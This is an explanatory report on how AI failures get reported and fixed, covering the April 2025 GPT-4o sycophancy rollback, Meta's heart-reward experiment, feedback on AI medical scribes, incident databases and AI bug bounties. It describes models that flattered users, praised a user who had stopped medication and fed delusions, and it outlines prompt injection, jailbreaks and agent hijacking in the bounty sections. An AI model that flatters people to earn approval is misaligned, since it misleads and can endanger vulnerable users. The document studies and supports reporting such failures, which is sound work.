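OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data.

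Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them). OpenAI thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before its release, the update had done well in an A/B test that compared the reactions of the few users who tried it with those of other users. But the test relied partly on the share of thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them. If the model had learned to do so through flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

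Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". Several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite a few people's impressions. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks that researchers and engineers find it hard to trust a gut feeling over numbers, especially when a release comes with perhaps hundreds of measurements.

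Soon after the release on 24 and 25 April, users posted examples of the new behaviour, some of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. Some people were trying to provoke such answers, according to Dai and colleagues, so the posts do not show how often ChatGPT gave them in ordinary use.

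By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and it began to act that night.

OpenAI writes that it had monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" over the weekend. It does not mention the public posts as a reason for the reversal, but both Lambert and Dai and colleagues think the backlash prompted it. This seems likely, though OpenAI's own data may also have played a part. OpenAI's use of user feedback as a score had helped cause the fault, and thumbs had looked good in the A/B test. The posts showed what had gone wrong because they contained actual answers that were obviously bad.

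OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### Was the thumbs data really to blame?

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from that episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. In a more controlled experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained software to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

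| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Effect on helpfulness and safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Both fell, helpfulness only slightly |
| 0.3 | +28% | Helpfulness fell further, safety by a similar amount |

In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The versions trained to get hearts were more positive and bubbly. When Han and colleagues pushed this training too far, the model learned to end its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a friendly conversation. The prediction software also penalized justified refusals, and removing some of the misleading examples from its training data barely helped.

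Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. New users whose share of hearts among their feedback was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Continued use is a reasonable measure of whether people like a product, but people may also return to a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

Training on preferences does not always make a chatbot more harmful, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the risks described above. The answers it chose were about as risky as answers picked at random, so this test gives no reason to expect such training to remove the harm.

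### Why posts on X may have worked better than posts on Reddit

Accounts of ChatGPT users with "spiritual delusions" appeared on Reddit around the time of the flattering update. Rolling Stone and the New York Times reported on similar cases. Such delusions are a much more serious harm than silly praise, but the reports did not lead to a comparably quick and public fix.

Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because X did some of what a reporting system does. Likes and reposts spread examples of flattery widely, which showed that the fault affected all kinds of users and that they agreed it was a fault. Reddit threads and magazine articles concentrated on individual stories, which a company can more easily dismiss as exceptions.

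They also offer a simpler explanation, which seems more convincing: a rollback could stop the flattery but not the delusions. Reddit also lets users vote posts up, so the two sites may not differ as much as the first explanation requires. Anyone at OpenAI could also reproduce the flattery within seconds by typing in a bad business idea, but nobody could reproduce weeks of conversation with a vulnerable person so quickly. Still, two cases that differ in so many ways cannot settle the question. A better test would be a fault that was easy to undo but reported only in scattered personal accounts.

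Combining many reports does not guarantee a fix. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of those videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

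Companies that rely on viral posts also hear mostly about faults that are funny, shocking and easy to show in a screenshot. A fault that affects a small group of people may never attract enough attention. Researchers can partly make up for this by analysing posts systematically. Dai and colleagues cite one such study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone tracking the posts could have noticed the increase almost as it happened, but could not have told from the posts alone how common such use was.

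### When a hospital collects the complaints

An organization that buys an AI product for its staff can collect their complaints itself. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large American hospital system whose doctors used Abridge, software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. Doctors could comment on each draft in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the software in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments, a rate of 0.93%.

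Only 55 doctors left comments, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and removed 77 that did not concern safety. The other 390 covered these topics.

| Topic | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Missing details in sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, misspelled names, references to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
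| Missing discussions, for example of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Missing or wrong history, diagnoses or treatment plans | 60 | 15.4% |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person, wrong past diagnoses | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organization | 34 | 8.7% |

A doctor who corrects one wrong dose may see it as a one-off, but 72 comments about medication give the hospital a reason to investigate. The hospital cannot change the software, but it can warn its doctors to check doses and can take the evidence to the maker. The study does not report any fix.

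The comments are a poor measure of how often the software makes mistakes. There was roughly one comment about medication for every 700 appointments, but doctors may correct many errors without commenting. The sleep medicine comments seem to come largely from a single specialist, so they do not show that the software is worse in that field. Sorting the comments automatically was also unreliable. The first attempt left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped, including some that clearly described safety problems.

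Doctors surveyed in the hospital system, most of whom used other scribes, reported similar problems, including invented diagnoses and incorrect vaccination records. But some wrote that the notes were accurate and that the software reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. Comments on individual notes would rarely mention such benefits, since people seldom write in to report that nothing went wrong.

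A company that makes such software can go from a complaint to a fix more directly. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 comments on Hyperscribe, a similar product from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. In one case, the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a better speech recognition service. Comments about this kind of error then became much rarer.

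Between September and December, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. The drop is encouraging, but it does not show that errors became less common, because both figures are shares of the comments received. Shah and colleagues recorded only six improvements from their investigations. In separate tests on 823 cases, three rounds of changes to the software's instructions and structure left its median score at about 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer AI models. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with the complaints.

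Hospitals could also learn from the corrections doctors make without commenting. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) compares AI-written hospital summaries with the versions doctors edited. It separates changes most doctors would make, such as adding a missing consultation, from personal style. At the hospital system that used Abridge, the same comparison could provide evidence from the 415 doctors who never left a comment, though it would still miss any error the doctor had not noticed.

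## What AI incident databases contain and who acts on them

Companies and hospitals rarely publish the complaints they collect, so outside researchers usually study AI failures through public catalogues, mainly the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Most entries in these four began as news stories.

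### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a published account of harm to the AIID through a web form. An editor then checks for an existing record of the same event and either adds the account to it or opens a new one. A new record requires a specific event in which someone suffered harm or came close to it. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A scam that uses a cloned voice qualifies even if a bank employee stops the victim from sending the money, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually does not qualify if nobody relied on it.

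The editor writes a description of about 500 characters and names the developer, the deployer, the system and those harmed. Editors do not judge whether every claim is true, so they add words such as "allegedly" where needed. Later articles, lawsuits and official decisions about the same event go into the same record.

AIM relies on software instead. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with a service covering more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The OECD says this produces about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. A model then uses three articles to write each entry's title, summary and details, such as severity. The OECD does not independently verify the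 articles.

Volunteers around the world maintain AIAAIC, as Xiao, Zou and colleagues note in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025). Like the AIID, it takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). It also covers controversies over matters such as job losses and misleading marketing, and its entries describe what happened after each incident. The MIT tracker relabels the AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) explains. It has no incidents of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same incidents twice.

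*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the other three catalogues. Merging duplicates and removing AIM entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these. The table's separate totals come from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for the AIID and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) for AIAAIC.

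| Catalogue | Source of entries | Who writes them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Published reports, mostly news, sent in by anyone | Editors | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| AIM | A news feed | Language models | 6,129 incidents not in the AIID or AIAAIC (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, mostly news, sent in by anyone | Volunteers | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
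| MIT tracker | The AIID | Adds labels only | Same incidents as the AIID |

### What news stories leave out

An analysis by the AI Incident Database (AIID) describes journalism as central to its work but imperfect. The database favours dramatic events reported in English, and it depends heavily on a few contributors. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had sent only one. The most active were current or former editors. One of them described ending the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident therefore doesn't reliably measure how much attention it received, let alone how much harm it did.

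The AIID also contains few failures that companies caught themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts exposed the rest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which automated monitors detected more than 60% of incidents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the cloud incidents were problems in running the services, but a failure that engineers find and repair quietly is unlikely to make the news.

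Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected internally showed signs of the monitoring that European law requires, compared with 5.3% of the others. This result is partly circular because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence that monitoring existed.

### Duplicates and disagreements over labels

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a crash and the lawsuit that follows a year later may appear as two incidents. AIID editors would put both in one record. But they sometimes keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, and separate records for individual events within it. There is also no agreed rule on whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm to many people, counts as one incident or several.

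Researchers who count incidents by type also depend on labels. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A count that uses one of these schemes therefore covers only part of the database.

Software can now label incidents fairly consistently. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and compared 100 of the results with a human coder's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92. A second, smaller Claude model agreed less well on who had deployed the system, with a kappa between 0.66 and 0.84 across three runs. High agreement means only that two readers understood the news story the same way, and the story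 itself may be wrong.

### Why rising counts do not show rising risk

The AIID roughly doubled in 22 months, from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,366 in March 2026. This growth doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because the database doesn't record how much people use AI. If use tripled over that period, the number of incidents per use fell by about 30%, but if use grew by only half, it rose by almost 40%. These estimates assume that journalists and editors found the same share of incidents throughout, and that the new entries described new events, though editors also add old ones.

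The OECD notes on AIM's website that, in the same data, AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. More stories about investment or new products could lower that share even if harm stayed the same, so the fall does not show that AI is getting safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention, some lose it and others fluctuate. Changes in method can also affect the numbers. AIM replaced its older software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries.

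NASA's long-established voluntary reporting system for aviation safety merges multiple reports of the same event. Even so, *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA states the reports cannot measure how often incidents happen or provide a stable trend.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for the total number of events, but a lower bound can rise simply because more people are looking for incidents.

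### What companies say afterwards

Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. Only five were official statements the organization volunteered. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other groups, or remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the organization, which often blamed a supplier or the user.

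The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report on a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The statements promised improvement but did not explain what the organizations had learned or would do differently. Longer responses can also leave this out. The AI Incident Database praises Facebook's detailed description of how it removed a network of manipulative accounts, but notes that the description did not cover how to prevent a recurrence.

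Companies rarely tell investors about specific incidents. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. Companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%), and after another 23 they reworded an existing warning to refer to the product, technology or harm involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies may have acknowledged many of these incidents elsewhere, but harms that cost a company no money have no obvious place in a document for investors.

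### How many incidents led to a fix

Three recent studies have tried to count what happened after incidents, and their results differ widely.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | AIAAIC incidents with a public statement from those responsible | 51% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Incidents with removal of content or a product recall | 11.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Incidents with a change to the AI's design or development | 10.6% |
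| Xiao and colleagues | Incidents with compensation | 6.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Incidents after which a product or feature was discontinued | 4.4% |
| Mumtaz and colleagues | AIID incidents with signs of recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | News articles that mention any "mitigation" | 71% |

Xiao and colleagues come closest to measuring fixes. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify what followed 1,060 incidents. Between 11% and 26% of the incidents led to at least one removal, design change or discontinuation, all of which could count as fixes. The figure is a range because one incident can lead to more than one of these. The true share of fixes is probably lower than this range suggests, because deleting one harmful video does not stop the system from producing or recommending another. However, companies also make changes without announcing them. GPT-4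 Turbo disagreed with human coders on 13% of the actions in a test sample, so the smallest percentages are especially rough.

The much higher figure from Mumtaz and colleagues has at least two possible explanations. They left out scams and impersonation, where there is often no single product to withdraw. They also searched for keywords related to recalls, suspensions and shutdowns, which could match an article that only mentions a demand for a shutdown.

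In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used software to extract "mitigation" from 9,705 articles about AI incidents and found some in 6,893. They counted articles rather than incidents, so an incident with 50 articles could count 50 times. Their categories of mitigation include lawsuits and denials of responsibility, and one of their examples includes YouTube's apology for disturbing videos in its children's app. This broad definition is useful for classifying reactions, but the resulting count is weak evidence of how often anyone repaired the product.

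Sources can differ on how a company responded to even a well-known AI failure. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, Xiao and colleagues report that the airline promised to update the system, while Popchanovska and colleagues report that it suspended the chatbot entirely. Both accounts may be true at different times, but a researcher who read only the first would miss the suspension.

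None of the three studies checked whether the failure became rarer afterwards, so the number of AI incidents that lead to a working fix is still unknown.

Xiao and colleagues' results give a better idea of who acts. AI companies took part in 109 of the 112 design changes, while regulators and other government bodies were involved in 220 of the 357 investigations and 101 of the 114 cases with penalties. Journalists investigated 77 incidents but could not force a change. The Rikers Island jail, for example, kept using a system that McKinsey had built to analyse violence there, even after ProPublica exposed problems with it. Allmendinger and colleagues list several cases in which companies did act, under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. In one, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

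### The case for pooling reports on one system

Dai and colleagues object that such catalogues collect news events about many different systems, which do not add up to an evaluation of any one of them. For example, one AIID entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The harm it describes is the decision to use the software, and the entry gives no specific case in which the software failed. Nobody has committed to acting on the entries either.

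In aggregated individual reporting, the proposed alternative, an administrator pools people's reports on one system and decides in advance what pattern would trigger action, such as a rollback or a formal investigation. The administrator can look for that pattern with a sequential test or a less formal method, such as grouping similar comments.

A company that acts as administrator can change its own product, but it can also define the scope narrowly or ignore the results. Outside administrators, such as hospitals and charities, cannot change the product, but they can pressure the supplier or go to the press or the courts.

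Dai and colleagues use two American reporting systems to show why pooling reports matters. Staff who monitor one of them, the vaccine database VAERS, look for reactions reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and can then investigate further and notify the public. VAERS does not always give the first warning, however. Doctors' published cases were the first sign of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination.

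The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees financial companies, forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. A customer may get a useful answer even if nobody else has the same problem, unlike in a system that looks only for patterns. But this process does not require anyone to check whether thousands of complaints have a common cause. The data would allow such a check, since academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together.

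Dai and colleagues add that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from this database have not led to enforcement or new laws. That may well be too strong, because they cite no search of the bureau's cases. The bureau can take enforcement action itself, and its staff could have used complaints to choose whom to investigate without saying so. Their point about how the two systems are designed does not depend on this claim.

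### Pooled evidence also needs someone who can use it

Mozilla's study of regretted YouTube videos used data that the public contributed through the RegretsReporter browser extension in 2020 and 2021. It found that people who did not speak English were the most seriously affected, but led to no confirmed change at YouTube.

FairFare collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out what they earn on average and how much they are underpaid. According to Dai and colleagues, drivers used the results to organize, and the figures directly affected legislation. FairFare probably had more effect than Mozilla's RegretsReporter partly because its findings reached people with some power over the outcome, while Mozilla had little more than publicity. Pay is also easier to measure than regret. Two projects are too few to separate these explanations, but RegretsReporter shows that good statistics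 are not enough to get a problem fixed.

Outside projects also struggle to survive. Many depend on grants, and UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues mention, no longer exists. Reports from the public can be noisy or biased, and people may organize to flood a system with complaints, as already happens with online reviews.

A public agency could avoid some of these problems. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the US road safety regulator already have recall and enforcement powers that cover some AI products. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks a reporting system uncovers without new powers specific to AI, and that the reports could help identify gaps in the law. Reports on a medical device would go to the FDA and reports on a car to the road safety regulator, but it is less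 clear who would be responsible for a general chatbot.

### What public catalogues are good for

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has not achieved its original aim. Its founders wanted developers to learn from each other's failures, as airlines do, but aviation databases draw on detailed investigations, while the AIID draws on news stories, which seldom explain the technical cause. One researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving car. This was possible largely because accident investigators had published reports on the crash, and most AI incidents have no such reports.

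They argue that the database is still valuable as a record of how people react to harm. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, the database's reports described parents organizing meetings, the school's response, a police investigation hampered by missing evidence, and calls for new laws. In 29% of the incidents with tagged responses, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, compared with 9.4% of all incidents. Most incidents in which both are unknown involve deepfakes. When victims cannot identify a company to complain to, they and others may turn to lawmakers instead.

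Xiao and colleagues found that laws or organizational policies changed after 7.5% of the AIAAIC incidents. South Korea, for example, banned the possession and viewing of sexually exploitative deepfakes after a journalist exposed their spread in schools. Legislators elsewhere can use the AIAAIC catalogue to find the case and compare responses, although the catalogue did not bring about the law.

Catalogues can also show what other sources omit. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings rarely mention harms to society, which they could show only by comparing the filings with an independent list of incidents. Richards and colleagues cite a study of a university course in which working with the AIID improved students' understanding of AI harms and increased their sense of urgency.

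Developers can also use individual entries that contain enough detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* collects failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and includes information about how each failure happened that the older catalogues do not require. Its creators use the entries as starting points for test scenarios and to find kinds of failure that existing tests do not cover. A single well-documented failure is enough for this purpose, so the unknown frequency of such failures matters much less.

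## What happens to flaws reported through AI bug bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty can act on a single report if the steps in it reproduce the flaw, without waiting for enough similar reports to show a pattern. The reporter has usually searched for a flaw, describes it in detail and expects an answer. Bounties have helped software companies find and fix ordinary security flaws, but many AI bounties exclude false and harmful answers, which make up much of what the public hears about AI failures.

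### The steps after a submission

The makers of curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, are unusually open about how they handle security reports. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, lists the steps in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). He verifies the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and publishes an advisory explaining it, while keeping in touch with the person who reported it.

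Staff at a paid programme must also check whether the report is in scope by comparing it with a published list of products and types of flaw. If it qualifies, they try to reproduce the flaw and then rate its severity, which largely determines the payment.

Repeat reports usually earn nothing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, excluded issues that the company already knew about. This saves money but loses information, because someone who runs into a known AI flaw has no financial reason to report that it is still happening. In drug safety, the second and third reports of a reaction turn a suspicion into a signal.

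### How many AI companies accept such reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists made by the market research firm Gartner.

| What the company offers | Share of 264 companies |
|---|---|
| A bounty that pays for flaws | 40% |
| A disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
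| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| No public way to report a flaw | 36% |

Only 8% of companies that make their own models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms, though outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach and attack.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

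| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be protected | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by extracting it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that would count as security problems in any software, or that threaten their own intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports about what a model tells people. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies in the AI Incident Database, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is partly because the database relies on news stories.

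A written policy also doesn't always show how a company handles reports. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed several. Other companies may also have accepted reports of AI flaws under a generally worded policy, but a researcher could not have known that in advance.

### What the four large companies pay for

OpenAI used to exclude problems with its models' behaviour from its bug bounty and took reports of them through a separate, unpaid form. On 25 March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from its safety and security programmes sort the submissions and can pass reports between the programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one need not be lost.

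| Programme | Main flaws it pays for | Top reward | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information, evasion of account restrictions | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, breaches of content rules without demonstrable harm |
| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Other subjects |
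| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | $20,000 | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues |

The $7,500 figure comes from *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and Google's amounts come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its list if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Researchers must recommend a remedy to earn the top reward. These rules should bring in useful reports, but they favour flaws that are easy to fix. Someone whose relative developed a delusion over weeks of conversation with a chatbot could describe serious harm but have no discrete remedy to suggest.

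Jailbreaks qualify for rewards only in private programmes on selected dangers. OpenAI doubled the biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000, so it takes some jailbreaks seriously. The scope of that programme changes with the product. It stopped accepting tests of GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026 and moved on to GPT-5.6.

Anthropic has gone further in extending bounties to model behaviour. According to Piao and colleagues, it invites reports on any safety concern with its model Claude, and it expanded its bounty to cover its safeguards because it believed outside attention would improve them. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. By August 2025, it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mostly to adjust rewards. Its list of flaws includes inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". That wording suits faults that appear every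 time, but many harmful answers appear only some of the time.

Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one.

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the others. These timetables ranged from a fixed period, such as 90 days, to as soon as possible. A company can meet such a deadline by replying to the researcher, even though the flaw may remain long afterwards.

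### Why Google sends harmful answers to the feedback button

Google opened a separate bounty for AI in October 2025. Two of its executives announced the rules in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). They asked people to report concerns about the content of an answer through the product's feedback function, because it records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and carry out long-term, model-wide training.

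Google has a good technical reason to want the version and context, but it could collect the same details through a bounty form, such as by letting researchers attach the conversation.

The feedback function also lacks much of what makes a bounty effective. A researcher who submits a flaw to the bounty can expect someone to check it, rate it and decide on a reward, while users of feedback buttons seldom get a reply. Google therefore moves reports of harmful answers from what is probably its strongest reporting channel to its weakest. Its safety teams may still study these reports carefully, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

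Google also told researchers that bounties exist to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse issues quickly, and are the wrong format for content problems. This argument would be more persuasive if the alternative gave people who report serious content problems a way to follow up.

### The reasons companies give for refusing

Eight companies in the survey excluded some AI flaws because the reports did not demonstrate enough impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited trouble reproducing the flaws, four considered the risk low, and two argued that they could not patch the flaws.

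Google says it excludes jailbreaks because each one affects only the session of the person who carries it out, and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if the main worry is a thief getting into someone else's account. It is weaker when a model gives dangerous instructions, because the person who asked may use them against others. It also doesn't address the risk to vulnerable users in their own sessions.

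Piao and colleagues argue in the companies' favour that the demand for software to prevent harmful content is fairly new, since nobody expects makers of spell-checkers to block grammar corrections in abusive messages. An important difference is that a chatbot writes the content itself.

OpenAI argued, more practically, that problems with a model's behaviour do not suit bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually need substantial research. This is a fair description of many such problems and a reason not to promise a quick repair, but it does not justify keeping weaker records of the reports.

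### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

When Stenberg repairs curl, he can usually find the faulty lines of code and change them. A model's flattery or bad medical advice comes from patterns it learned in training rather than from specific lines of code, and the same request may produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time.

This makes a flaw harder to confirm. If it appears in one attempt in ten, an engineer who makes five attempts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Checking a repair takes even more attempts. The last column of the table gives the number of clean runs needed to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired flaw below 5%, assuming that the runs are independent.

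| How often the flaw appears | Chance of missing it in five attempts | Clean runs needed after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

OpenAI's bug bounty accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time, which lets staff confirm a report in a few attempts. But this rule excludes attacks that work less often, and those can still hurt many people if the product is popular. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed against about 1,000 of 100,000 exposed users.

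A company can quickly add a filter, but it may block only the wording in the report, as with Google's first removal of AI Overviews from searches about liver tests. If staff test only the original request, they will record the flaw as fixed. Testing many rewordings, including some that the filter's builders have not seen, would be a better check.

Retraining can change the underlying behaviour, but it may change other behaviour too. Even when Anthropic only instructed Claude to write less, other behaviour changed. A company therefore has to repeat its other safety and quality tests after each repair. It may reasonably wait to combine several repairs in one update, but researchers waiting for an answer will see the delay and not the reason for it.

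Piao and colleagues compare AI to conventional software, where companies have long shipped insecure products and fixed them later. They expect AI companies to keep adding defences that researchers then break. If so, repeated bounty reports can show whether each defence lasts longer than the one before, but a bounty will not make a model permanently safe.

### When the fault belongs to someone else

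Many AI products are built on another company's model. If a shop's chatbot leaks customer data, the cause may be the model or the instructions or access the shop gave it, and a customer cannot easily tell which. The shop may be unable to repair the model, and the model's maker may not know how the shop set it up.

Among companies that make models, 48% have a policy that mentions AI flaws, compared with 17% of other companies. A researcher who finds a flaw in an app is therefore likely to get no guidance from the app's maker. Piao and colleagues recommend that app companies either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or disclose which model they use, so that researchers can report to the model's maker directly.

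Ordinary software has the same problem. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how staff at a large American power company asked the curl team to update a copy of curl's library on their Windows computers because a scanner had found known flaws in it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed that copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Companies that run AI models on their own servers have an advantage because they can change the model for every app at once, though they can't do this for models that others have downloaded.

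A flaw may also affect several companies' models. Piao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported the same weakness to several providers of commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most providers did not fix it at the time.

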